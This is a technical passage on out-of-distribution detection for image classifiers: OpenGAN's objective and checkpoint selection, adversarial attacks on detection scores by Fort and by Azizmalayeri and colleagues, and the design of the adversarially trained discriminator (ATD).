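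The other idea is to train an ordinary GAN on the closed set and use its discriminator as the detector, which requires no real outliers for training. Earlier researchers had found that this worked badly. Kong and Ramanan blamed unstable training. Because the generator and discriminator keep changing in response to each other, the discriminator's ability to detect real outliers can rise and fall from one epoch to the next.

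Researchers before OpenGAN had mostly kept the generator's images and discarded the discriminator. Lee and colleagues' "confident classifier" trains a generator to make images at the edge of the closed set. A GAN loss keeps the images close to real ones, while a second term rewards images for which the classifier gives every class equal probability. The classifier is also trained to be uncertain about these images. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) describes G-OpenMax, which uses a generator that takes a class label as input. Ge and colleagues gave it mixtures of labels, kept the resulting images that a classifier got wrong, and trained on them as an extra "unknown" class. This helped with handwritten digits and symbols but did not clearly improve results on natural images, where the generated images looked unrealistic or collapsed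 into a single class. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) describes OSRCI, which also adds generated images to the training data, choosing ones close to training examples but outside every known class.

### The objective and its two versions

OpenGAN trains one discriminator on real and generated outliers together:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right].$$

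The first two terms are the binary classifier's objective. The third comes from the ordinary GAN objective and treats the generator's fakes $G(z)$ as additional outliers. The weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_G$ control the influence of the real outliers and the fakes, respectively. In experiments on street scenes, Kong and Ramanan fixed $\lambda_o$ at 1 and tried values of $\lambda_G$ from 0.05 to 0.90.

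Setting $\lambda_G = 0$ gives the binary classifier. Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ gives an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. OpenGAN-0 never trains on real outliers, but Kong and Ramanan still use some to choose which version of the discriminator to keep.

The pixel version of OpenGAN generates and classifies whole images. The feature version first trains a ResNet18 classifier on the closed set and freezes it. The classifier turns each real image into 512 features, taken from just before its classification layer. The generator makes fake vectors of 512 features from 64 random numbers, and the discriminator receives only feature vectors. Kong and Ramanan reasoned that realistic images are hard to generate and that detection doesn't require them. The generator and discriminator are about 2 MB each in the feature version, compared with 14 MB and 11 MB in the pixel version.

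The feature discriminator has five fully connected layers, with batch normalisation after each of the first four. Batch normalisation rescales values using the mean and spread of the current batch. During testing, a network normally uses fixed averages from training instead, so that an image's score doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Kong and Ramanan saved a copy of the discriminator, called a checkpoint, after each training epoch. They tried keeping the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. OpenGAN-0's AUROC on real outliers peaked at intermediate checkpoints, and longer training didn't reliably improve it.

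They also measured how accurately each checkpoint separated real in-distribution images from fakes and from real outliers. Across 50 epochs on three datasets, the two accuracies were unrelated. Most checkpoints separated the fakes easily, whether or not they detected real outliers well.

Kong and Ramanan tested every checkpoint on a validation set of in-distribution images and real outliers, and kept the one that best separated the two. They found the real outliers crucial, although *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes labelled closed-set data as enough to find the stopping point. So even OpenGAN-0 uses real outliers, though only to select a model and not to train one.

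### Results on held-out classes

In the first experiment, Kong and Ramanan split each dataset by class. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, six random classes formed the closed set and the other four served as outliers. For TinyImageNet the split was 20 and 180. These are AUROCs averaged over five random splits:

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.577 |
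| OpenMax | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.811 | 0.576 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.809 |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.795 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.907 |

On CIFAR-10, G-OpenMax had reached 0.675 and OSRCI 0.699, both lower than plain OpenMax. Kong and Ramanan copied those two figures from earlier papers, so the networks may differ. They also applied their approach to BiGAN, a type of GAN that can reconstruct its input. On CIFAR-10 pixels, its discriminator reached 0.968, compared with 0.924 for the usual score based on reconstruction error.

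The AUROCs in the table are probably optimistic, because Kong and Ramanan appear to have chosen the checkpoints on the same validation images they used to report results. The discriminator never trained on the four held-out CIFAR-10 classes, but they picked the checkpoint that happened to detect those classes best. A detector in use would face outliers that were not used to select its checkpoint.

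### Results on other datasets

The second experiment addresses this problem. With all of TinyImageNet as the closed set, Kong and Ramanan used one outside dataset at a time for training or checkpoint selection and tested on four: CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes (street scenes photographed from a car). Their published averages include tests on the same dataset that supplied the training or validation outliers. Leaving those out gives the following AUROCs for the 12 combinations in which the test outliers came from a different dataset:

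| Outliers used in training | Pixels, mean | Pixels, worst | Features, mean | Features, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only (binary classifier) | 0.51 | 0.100 | 0.89 | 0.699 |
| Generated only (OpenGAN-0) | 0.94 | 0.550 | 0.98 | 0.934 |
| Real and generated (OpenGAN) | 0.96 | 0.835 | 0.98 | 0.967 |

Generated outliers make a large difference on pixels and a smaller one on features, because switching to features already improves the binary classifier a great deal. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the closed-set features, with no generator, averaged 0.945 in these experiments, compared with OpenGAN's 0.984. Both averages include the tests on the validation dataset. Much of the feature version's success therefore comes from the closed-set classifier that supplies the features.

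Adding real outliers to the generated ones barely changes the mean but improves the worst case. It also seems to make checkpoint selection less important. In this comparison OpenGAN used its last checkpoint, while OpenGAN-0 used one chosen on validation outliers.

Kong and Ramanan report two different averages for the binary pixel classifier, 0.634 and 0.772, in what should be the same set of experiments, and don't explain the difference. The gap between real and generated outliers on pixels is too large for this discrepancy to matter much, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may not mean anything.

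### Strollers in street scenes

In the third experiment, the detector had to find outliers pixel by pixel. The usual Cityscapes benchmark divides the pixels of street scenes into 19 classes, such as road, car and building, and ignores pixels outside those classes. Kong and Ramanan used the ignored pixels as outliers. They belong to objects such as strollers, wheelchairs and bridges, which are hard to detect as outliers because they appear in the same streets as the 19 classes and were photographed by the same camera. A standard network had labelled a stroller as a motorcycle.

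On the features of a segmentation network, real outliers helped more than generated ones. A binary classifier trained only on real outliers reached an AUROC of 0.861. OpenGAN-0, which trains without real outliers, reached 0.709, slightly below the maximum softmax probability at 0.721. Combining real and generated outliers gave the best result, 0.885. In that run, tuning on ten validation images had set $\lambda_G$ to 0.05, so the generated outliers had a twentieth of the real outliers' weight.

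The feature version of OpenGAN didn't need many real outliers to reach this score. With outlier pixels from 10 training images it scored 0.761, with 50 images 0.849, and with 200 images 0.891, about as good as with 2,900. OpenGAN-0 beat the binary classifier when there were only 10 outlier images, but the classifier did better with 50.

Generated outliers did well in the second experiment and poorly here, probably for two reasons. The real training outliers from Cityscapes were the same kind of object as the test outliers, whereas training on MNIST digits teaches a discriminator little about street scenes. The test outliers here were also closer to the closed set, and a stroller is much harder to tell from a motorcycle than a digit is from a photograph.

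### What a perfect generator would teach

It is tempting to conclude that a better generator would cover more outliers and so produce a better detector. The objective itself suggests otherwise. Suppose the generator is fixed, and let $p_{\mathrm{in}}$, $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$ be the densities of in-distribution data, real training outliers and generated outliers. Write $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{gen}}$ for the weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_G$. At a particular input $x$, the discriminator then has to maximise

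$$a \log D + b \log(1-D), \qquad a = p_{\mathrm{in}}(x), \quad b = w_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x) + w_{\mathrm{gen}}\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x).$$

The derivative with respect to $D$ is $a/D - b/(1-D)$, which is zero at $D = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Compared with the formula for an ordinary GAN, the best discriminator gains a term for real outliers and a weight on each kind of outlier:

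$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + w_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x) + w_{\mathrm{gen}}\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)}.$$

Now take CIFAR-10 as the closed set and MNIST digits as the real training outliers, with a weight of 0.5 on each outlier term. Flowers are absent from both datasets, so the discriminator can learn about them only from the generator. Three possible generators lead to these scores:

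| What the generator makes | $D$ on CIFAR-10 images | $D$ on digits | $D$ on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flowers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half flowers, half perfect CIFAR-10 images | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only perfect CIFAR-10 images | 2/3 | 0 | not determined |

In the last row $p_{\mathrm{gen}} = p_{\mathrm{in}}$, so on a CIFAR-10 image the formula gives $p_{\mathrm{in}} / (p_{\mathrm{in}} + 0.5\,p_{\mathrm{in}}) = 2/3$. The generator has achieved what its loss rewards, but the discriminator has learned nothing from it about unseen outliers. As in an ordinary GAN, the objective does not determine the flower's score. The fakes only lower the score of legitimate images from 1 to 2/3, which brings it closer to the digits' score.

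The most informative fakes come partway through training, when the generator makes things that resemble the closed set without belonging to it. Earlier fakes are close to noise and easy to reject, while a perfectly trained generator would produce copies of the closed set. Kong and Ramanan saw hints of this in the street scenes. To visualise the features that OpenGAN-0 generated, they looked up the closest matching patches in the training photographs, and some showed bridges and the backs of traffic signs, which are outside the 19 classes.

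This is why training error is a poor way to choose the best checkpoint. Training error measures how well the discriminator handles the current fakes, so a checkpoint can reject every fake and still accept flowers. Validation outliers test the discriminator on kinds of inputs that the generator may have missed.

The formula doesn't fully explain why OpenGAN-0's checkpoints vary so much. Kong and Ramanan warned that a GAN discriminator eventually becomes unable to tell fakes from real data, but over the 50 epochs they plotted, it mostly recognised the fakes easily, so the generator was far from perfect. Unstable training seems to explain the variation better. The derivation also treats each input separately, while a real network extrapolates between inputs and may retain some of what it learned from earlier fakes.

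Checkpoint selection depends heavily on the validation outliers. The pixel version of OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 0.550 on MNIST, barely above chance, when the validation outliers came from CIFAR-10, but 0.993 when they were images of house numbers. OpenGAN-0 doesn't train on outliers, so the difference must come from tuning and selection, or from random variation between runs. Kong and Ramanan acknowledged that a biased validation set could ruin the detector. They also found that the discriminator's outputs were poorly calibrated, so the threshold couldn't safely be left at 0.5 and would also need adjusting.

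### Generators with a different goal

If imitation is the wrong goal for a generator of outliers, one can change its loss, as Lee and colleagues had already done in 2017 for their confident classifier. They used a two-dimensional example with two classes to argue for outliers near the boundary. When they scattered 100 training outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident near the classes. With the same number in a square 40 units wide around the classes, it was confident only where there was in-distribution data. On similar data, an ordinary GAN generated samples in the dense middle of the distribution, while their modified GAN generated them around the edge.

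*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) repeated the joint training of generator and classifier but did not reliably reproduce that result. Even after much tuning, the generated samples covered only part of the boundary, and a detector trained on them could still be overconfident along the rest.

In *SEE-OoD*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) rewarded the generator for samples that the detector scores as outliers, the opposite of OpenGAN's reward. They used a small set of real outliers to guide the detector, which in turn guided the generator. A perfect generator trained this way would not reproduce the closed set, which avoids the problem in the last row of the table. The samples may still miss outliers that appear later, since the generator depends on what the detector currently scores as an outlier.

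Kong and Ramanan left OpenGAN's resistance to adversarial perturbations for future work, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues took up the question the following year.

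## Testing the detectors by attacking their scores, 2022

At the start of 2022, the best detectors of near outliers were large pre-trained networks. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 could separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.980, compared with a human benchmark of about 0.960. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Stanislav Fort attacked the detection scores of such networks and found them very fragile. Later that year, Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same to the defences designed to withstand attack.

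### Large pre-trained networks at 1/255

Fort showed on single images that the attack works in both directions. It made a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab score as an outlier and a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane score as in-distribution. To measure how much AUROC fell, he perturbed only the outliers, which were 128 CIFAR-10 images. He moved every pixel value in 30 tiny steps, each in the direction that made the image score as more in-distribution. He then interpolated between the steps to find each image's score at a perturbation of 1/255, and compared these scores with the scores of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images.

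He also tested CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text and needs no training on CIFAR-100. The detector receives the class names of both datasets, and its score is the image's best match among the in-distribution names minus its best match among the outlier names.

The vision transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so CIFAR images, which are 32 × 32, have to be enlarged first. In the main experiments, the attacker altered the enlarged image. In a further test on only 32 outliers, the attacker altered the original image instead.

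| Detection score | Clean | Enlarged image attacked | Original image attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 | not reported |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 | 0.931 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 | 0.901 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 | not reported |

Most of the damage depends on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged. The enlarged image has 144 times as many values to change, and it can contain fine patterns that enlarging a 32 × 32 image cannot produce. For a camera that takes high-resolution photographs, the larger drop is the relevant one. But most defences work on CIFAR images at their original size, so comparing their results with the 0.413 would be unfair.

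Fort recommended two easy improvements, using the relative Mahalanobis distance and averaging the scores of several networks. With the plain distance, two networks that scored 0.561 and 0.549 alone under attack reached 0.687 together. With the relative distance, they scored 0.698 and 0.685 alone and 0.786 together. The gain from averaging is plausible because the attacker has to find one perturbation that fools both networks.

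The case for the relative distance is weaker. It did worse than the plain distance when the attacker altered the original images, and its advantage was smaller on SVHN house numbers. There, the attack lowered the plain distance's result from 0.994 to 0.345 and the relative distance's from 0.972 to 0.432. The SVHN results also show that far outliers, which are easier to detect when unperturbed, aren't necessarily easier to detect under attack.

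### One attack on every defence

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked 26 detectors with the same end-to-end PGD attack at 8/255, eight times Fort's budget. Two were the feature and pixel versions of OpenGAN. The other 24 combined six classifiers with the four scores: maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax. One of the six was an undefended vision transformer. The other five were defences that they retrained at 8/255:

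- AT, ordinary adversarial training on the closed set;
- HAT, a variant of adversarial training that gives up less clean accuracy;
- OSAD, which adds denoising, reconstruction and rotation tasks;
- AOE, adversarial training with unperturbed outliers;
- ALOE, adversarial training with perturbed outliers.

The closed sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test outliers came from eight datasets: MNIST digits, TinyImageNet, three scene datasets (Places365, LSUN and iSUN), a bird dataset, a flower dataset, and COIL-100, which contains household objects. The attack on these detectors took ten steps from one random starting point. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also ran a separate 100-step attack on ATOM.

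These are the average AUROCs for CIFAR-10. Each of the five defences appears with the score that gave it the best average across the four settings.

| Detector | Clean | In | Out | In-and-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
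| AT, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| AOE, OpenMax | 0.797 | 0.528 | 0.586 | 0.298 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |

The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on clean images but among the worst under attack. Given an in-distribution image and an outlier, it almost always ranked them correctly before the attack and almost always wrongly after both were perturbed. Perturbing only the in-distribution images hurt it much more than perturbing only the outliers, perhaps because a distance can grow almost without limit but cannot drop below zero, so it is easier to make an in-distribution image look unusual than to make an outlier look typical. With the maximum softmax probability, perturbing the outliers did more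 damage, giving an AUROC of 0.172 ("Out") compared with 0.448 for perturbing the in-distribution images ("In").

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) perturbs each test image to lower its score and uses the lowest score found. This relies on in-distribution images' scores falling less than outliers' scores. The paper recommends using the method with an adversarially trained network. But in the "Out" setting an attacker tries to raise outliers' scores, so the greater stability of in-distribution scores doesn't show that a detector would withstand the attack.

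HAT was the best defence even though it trains on no outliers, which casts some doubt on ALOE's approach of training on perturbed ones. Perturbing the training outliers had clearly helped in ALOE's original experiments, at a budget of 1/255. In the new test at 8/255, AOE and ALOE were practically equal when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, at 0.298 and 0.287. At this budget, the classifier's resistance to perturbations seems to have mattered more than whether it had seen outliers.

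On CIFAR-100, HAT was again the best defence, this time with the Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC was 0.810 on clean images, 0.587 for "In", 0.603 for "Out" and 0.363 for "In-and-Out". MNIST raised the "In-and-Out" average considerably, because HAT's AUROC there was 0.943, while its average over the other seven datasets was 0.28.

The relative Mahalanobis distance was not a general remedy. On CIFAR-10, with both in-distribution inputs and outliers under attack, its AUROC averaged 0.109 over the six classifiers, compared with 0.196 for the plain distance and 0.239 for OpenMax. On CIFAR-100 with only the outliers under attack, the setting closest to Fort's test, the relative distance averaged 0.348 and the plain distance 0.456. The relative distance still did better on the vision transformer in that setting, with 0.361 against 0.279, so its benefit may be specific to that kind of network.

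### How far to trust the numbers

An attack gives only an upper bound on a detector's robustness, because a better attack might reduce its performance further. For example, Chen and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.889 for ATOM under an attack on outliers at 8/255, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 0.447 at the same perturbation limit. The new attack took 100 steps instead of 40, but the outlier datasets also differed, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

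But Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, also found ATOM and ACET much less robust than Chen and colleagues had reported. They retrained both methods and perturbed only the outliers, with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. With CIFAR-10 as the closed set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ATOM scored 0.217 and ACET 0.040. Chen and colleagues' published models did even worse.

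These defences train the network to give a constant output around outliers. Where the output is flat, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even if a damaging image lies a little further away. Meinke and colleagues got around this by starting from several points, including a version of the image with its contrast reduced as far as the perturbation limit allowed. They ran two versions of PGD, one with 500 steps and five restarts, and added an attack that doesn't use gradients. For each image they kept the perturbation that fooled the detector most.

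ATOM did better with CIFAR-100 as the closed set, scoring 0.503 against CIFAR-10 outliers and between 0.670 and 0.807 against the other three kinds. This robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, 68.3% compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues also found that training either method sometimes produced almost no robustness, and they suspected that a more sophisticated attack could lower the remaining scores.

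Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran their attack on HAT and OSAD with up to 100 steps and found that ten were enough. ALOE's scores are less certain than HAT's because they did not report this check for ALOE, which also learns a flat output around outliers. More steps from one starting point wouldn't necessarily strengthen the attack on ALOE.

OpenGAN's clean AUROC of 0.971 may be too high, because Kong and Ramanan's procedure tests the discriminator in training mode, where batch normalisation makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch. If a batch contains only flowers, for example, its averages carry information about the whole batch that a detector judging one image at a time wouldn't have. Azizmalayeri and colleagues pointed out this leak but kept the procedure for OpenGAN to follow its designers' instructions.

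The attacked scores of the feature version are also hard to interpret. Halving the attack budget to 4/255 raised its "In-and-Out" AUROC only from 0.266 to 0.318, but a network with no adversarial training should gain much more from a smaller budget. Perhaps the dependence on the batch interfered with the attack. Whatever the reason, the 0.266 is poor evidence that OpenGAN's features gave it any robustness of its own.

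### Attacking the classifier instead

OSAD's reputation rested on attacks that targeted its classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it both ways at 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the closed set:

| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| Detection score | 77.7% | 0.544 |

Without any attack, OSAD's detection AUROC was 0.827. An attack that made the classifier wrong on more than half of the images therefore barely lowered the detector's AUROC. A researcher who ran only that attack would conclude that OSAD resists perturbations of 8/255, but a perturbation of the same size aimed at the detection score reduces the AUROC to near chance.

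A photograph of a cat that has been altered so that the classifier labels it a dog still looks in-distribution. To defeat the detector, the perturbation has to make the photograph look unlike every class. It can do this while leaving "cat" as the most likely of the ten classes, which is why the classifier still gets 77.7% right under the second attack. A system that both classifies and detects therefore needs both tests.

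The 0.544 matches OSAD's result in the "In" setting, so this comparison apparently perturbed only the in-distribution images. Perturbing the outliers as well lowered OSAD's result to 0.251.

### Half the budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test at 4/255 without retraining the models. On CIFAR-10, HAT with OpenMax scored 0.729 for "In", 0.741 for "Out" and 0.633 for "In-and-Out". Of the 20 combinations of a defence and a score, seven stayed above 0.5 when the attack perturbed both sides, and none fell below 0.5 when it perturbed only one. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance still dropped to 0.004 under the two-sided attack.

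These results also allow a check of the claim that attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget. Suppose that an attack moves a detection score by an amount proportional to the budget. Then moving both scores in a pair by 4/255 worth of attack closes the same gap as moving one of them by 8/255 worth, and the AUROCs should agree. For most of the defences they do:

| CIFAR-10 detector | In, 8/255 | Out, 8/255 | In-and-Out, 4/255 |
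|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.633 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis distance | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.579 |
| AOE, OpenMax | 0.528 | 0.586 | 0.559 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.535 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.373 |

ALOE is the exception, since doubling the budget barely changed its AUROC when the attacker perturbed only in-distribution images, from 0.667 at 4/255 to 0.664 at 8/255. Either 4/255 was enough to do nearly all the possible damage, or the attack at 8/255 failed to find the more damaging perturbations that the larger budget allowed. A stronger attack would be needed to tell which.

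For the other defences, an "In-and-Out" result at 8/255 is roughly equivalent to what a one-sided attack would give at 16/255, twice the budget these models were trained for.

### Worse than random?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote in their abstract that almost all of the earlier defences "perform worse than a random detection" under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is true when both sides are attacked, where no earlier detector averaged more than 0.415. It is not true of one-sided attacks, because nine of the 20 combinations of a defence and a score stayed above 0.5 in both one-sided settings. These nine included all four combinations that used HAT and at least one each for OSAD, AOE and ALOE, but none that used ordinary adversarial training.

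In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues call one-sided attacks "more reasonable in practice". They included the two-sided attack to show how far detection scores can move. This purpose is more modest than the abstract suggests, which considerably weakens the paper's main claim.

Others exclude attacks on in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues argue that an imperceptible change cannot turn a flower into an airplane, so a detector should keep rejecting the flower. They consider a perturbed airplane harder to judge, because it is still an ordinary airplane if the perturbation resembles camera noise, but an unusual perturbation might make it something the detector should flag. Protecting in-distribution images also lowers clean accuracy, which they wanted to preserve. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) likewise defines a robust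 detector as one that still recognises outliers after an attacker has perturbed them.

That definition leaves out Chen and colleagues' example of a stop sign altered so that the detector rejects it. Even if the altered image can fairly be called unusual, the car still misses the sign, which is a good reason to report "In" as well as "Out".

It is harder to think of an attacker who needs both attacks at once, because each attack concerns one image, and someone who perturbs a stop sign gains nothing by perturbing a flower in the opposite direction. But a detector has a single threshold and may face both kinds of attacker over its lifetime. Lowering the threshold makes it accept more perturbed signs, but also more perturbed flowers. The "In-and-Out" AUROC summarises that trade-off, so it is a meaningful worst case for a system in which every input may come from an attacker.

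Even then, a detector with an AUROC below 0.5 can do better than a coin toss at a given threshold. In the small example from the introduction to these attacks, with both sides perturbed, the in-distribution inputs scored 0.66, 0.56 and 0.36, the outliers scored 0.74, 0.54 and 0.44, and the AUROC was 0.44. A threshold of 0.55, which separated the two groups perfectly before the attack, still accepts two of the three in-distribution inputs and rejects two of the three outliers. It is therefore right on four of the six inputs, while a coin toss would be right on three on average. The AUROC is lower because it averages over all thresholds, including bad ones. Judging how a real detector would fare requires its error rates at a threshold fixed before the attack, but the re-evaluation reports only AUROCs.

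Results also varied among the eight outlier datasets in the average. When both in-distribution and outlier images were attacked, ALOE's AUROC stayed just above 0.5 on LSUN and iSUN but was near 0.2 on the other six. One of the eight is a questionable outlier set for CIFAR-10 because it consists of bird photographs, and "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat these images as near outliers, but accepting them is hardly a mistake for a detector trained on birds. HAT with OpenMax had its lowest clean AUROC, 0.741, on this set.

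The headline claim is more accurate for harder closed sets. With CIFAR-100 at 8/255, only two of the 20 combinations, HAT and ALOE each with the Mahalanobis distance, stayed above 0.5 in both one-sided settings. With TinyImageNet as the closed set, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the vision transformer, AT, HAT and ALOE at 4/255, and none reached 0.5 in any attacked setting. HAT with the Mahalanobis distance came closest, with 0.498 for "In" and 0.495 for "Out". Robust classification was also still weak on this dataset, with adversarially trained classifiers labelling fewer than 20% of images correctly under an 8/255 attack.

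## How the adversarially trained discriminator works, 2022

After attacking the earlier defences, Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). It builds on the feature version of OpenGAN, in which a discriminator learns to separate the features of in-distribution images from those of real and generated outliers. ATD instead takes its features from an adversarially trained network and trains its discriminator on perturbed images rather than clean ones.

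ATD consists of three networks. The feature extractor $f$ turns an image into a vector of features. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into a vector of the same length. The discriminator $D$ receives a vector from either network and outputs the probability that it came from an in-distribution image. Testing requires only the extractor and the discriminator. The detection score for an image $x$ is $D(f(x))$, and a high score indicates that the image is in-distribution.

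### One training step

With CIFAR-10 as the closed set, the real training outliers come from Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of dishes. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of CIFAR-10 images and perturb each with PGD so that $D(f(x))$ falls. A photograph of a cat now scores as less familiar, though it still shows a cat.
2. Take a batch of Food-101 images and perturb them the other way, so that $D(f(x))$ rises.
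3. Pass both perturbed batches through the extractor to get their features.
4. Draw random vectors $z$ and turn them into generated features $G(z)$. Leave these unperturbed.
5. Update the discriminator to raise its output on the CIFAR-10 features and lower it on the Food-101 features and the generated ones.
6. Update the generator to raise the discriminator's output on generated features.

The training command that Azizmalayeri and colleagues published with their code sets a batch size of 128, ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 0.0313, or about 8/255. Each update attacks two batches, so it needs about twenty extra forward and backward passes through the extractor and the discriminator.

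The whole procedure amounts to one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log \min_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D(f(x^*))\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\log\left(1-\max_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D(f(x^*))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right].$$

The minimum inside the first term is the attack on the cat, and the maximum inside the second is the attack on the food. The third term contains no attack and is the only one that involves the generator.

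Real outliers have weight $\alpha$ in training and generated ones have weight $1-\alpha$. Together they have a weight of 1, the same as the in-distribution images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, weighting both kinds of outliers equally.

ATD's min-max objective is optimized over $G$ and $D$ only, so the extractor's weights stay fixed during training. The extractor is a classifier without its last layer, and putting that layer back restores the classifier with its original accuracy. The same network can therefore both classify known objects and supply the features for rejecting unknown ones.

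Fixed weights also limit what the discriminator can do. If an attacker can perturb an image of a flower until its features are identical to those of a cat image, no discriminator can separate the two. Where the features still differ, adversarial training can teach the discriminator to rely on the features that perturbations barely change and ignore the rest.

### A step in numbers

Suppose the discriminator gives a clean photograph of a cat 0.9, a clean picture of a salad 0.2 and a generated feature vector 0.3. The attack lowers the cat's output to 0.6 and raises the salad's to 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and natural logarithms, the three terms are:

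| Term | Output, clean | Output, attacked | Value, clean | Value, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, $\log D$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.105 | −0.511 |
| Salad, $0.5\log(1-D)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.112 | −0.347 |
| Generated vector, $0.5\log(1-D)$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.178 | −0.178 |
| Total | | | −0.395 | −1.036 |

The in-distribution term fell the most, accounting for 63% of the total decrease, because the salad's term is multiplied by 0.5. Without that factor, the salad's term would have fallen by 0.470, more than the cat's 0.405.

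The attack also changes which of the three examples most influences the next update. A discriminator usually ends with the sigmoid function, which turns an unrestricted number $s$ into a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. As $s$ increases, $\log D$ rises at the rate $1-D$ and $\log(1-D)$ falls at the rate $D$. On clean inputs, the update therefore pushes the cat's $s$ up with a strength of 0.1, the salad's down with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the generated vector's down with 0.15. After the attack, the strengths are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, so the generated vector has the least influence in ATD, although it would have the most in ordinary training.

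The generator is then trained against the discriminator using only the last term. If an update to the generator raised the discriminator's output on this vector from 0.3 to 0.4, the term would fall from −0.178 to −0.255.

### The robust feature extractor

The extractor comes from helper-based adversarial training (HAT), the method behind the strongest of the earlier defences in the re-evaluation. Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on clean images, and HAT addresses this side effect. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) examined how adversarial training moves a network's decision boundary, such as the border between the images it labels "cat" and those it labels "dog". The distance from a training image to this boundary is the margin. Robustness at 8/255 requires a margin of at least 8/255,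 but adversarial training pushed the boundary much further away than that in some directions, which reduced accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and attributes part of the lost accuracy to it.

HAT pulls the border back by adding deliberately mislabelled images to the training. For one image $x$ with label $y$ and perturbed version $x^*$, the loss, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes out in full, is

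$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^*)\right) \;-\; \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = x + 2(x^*-x).$$

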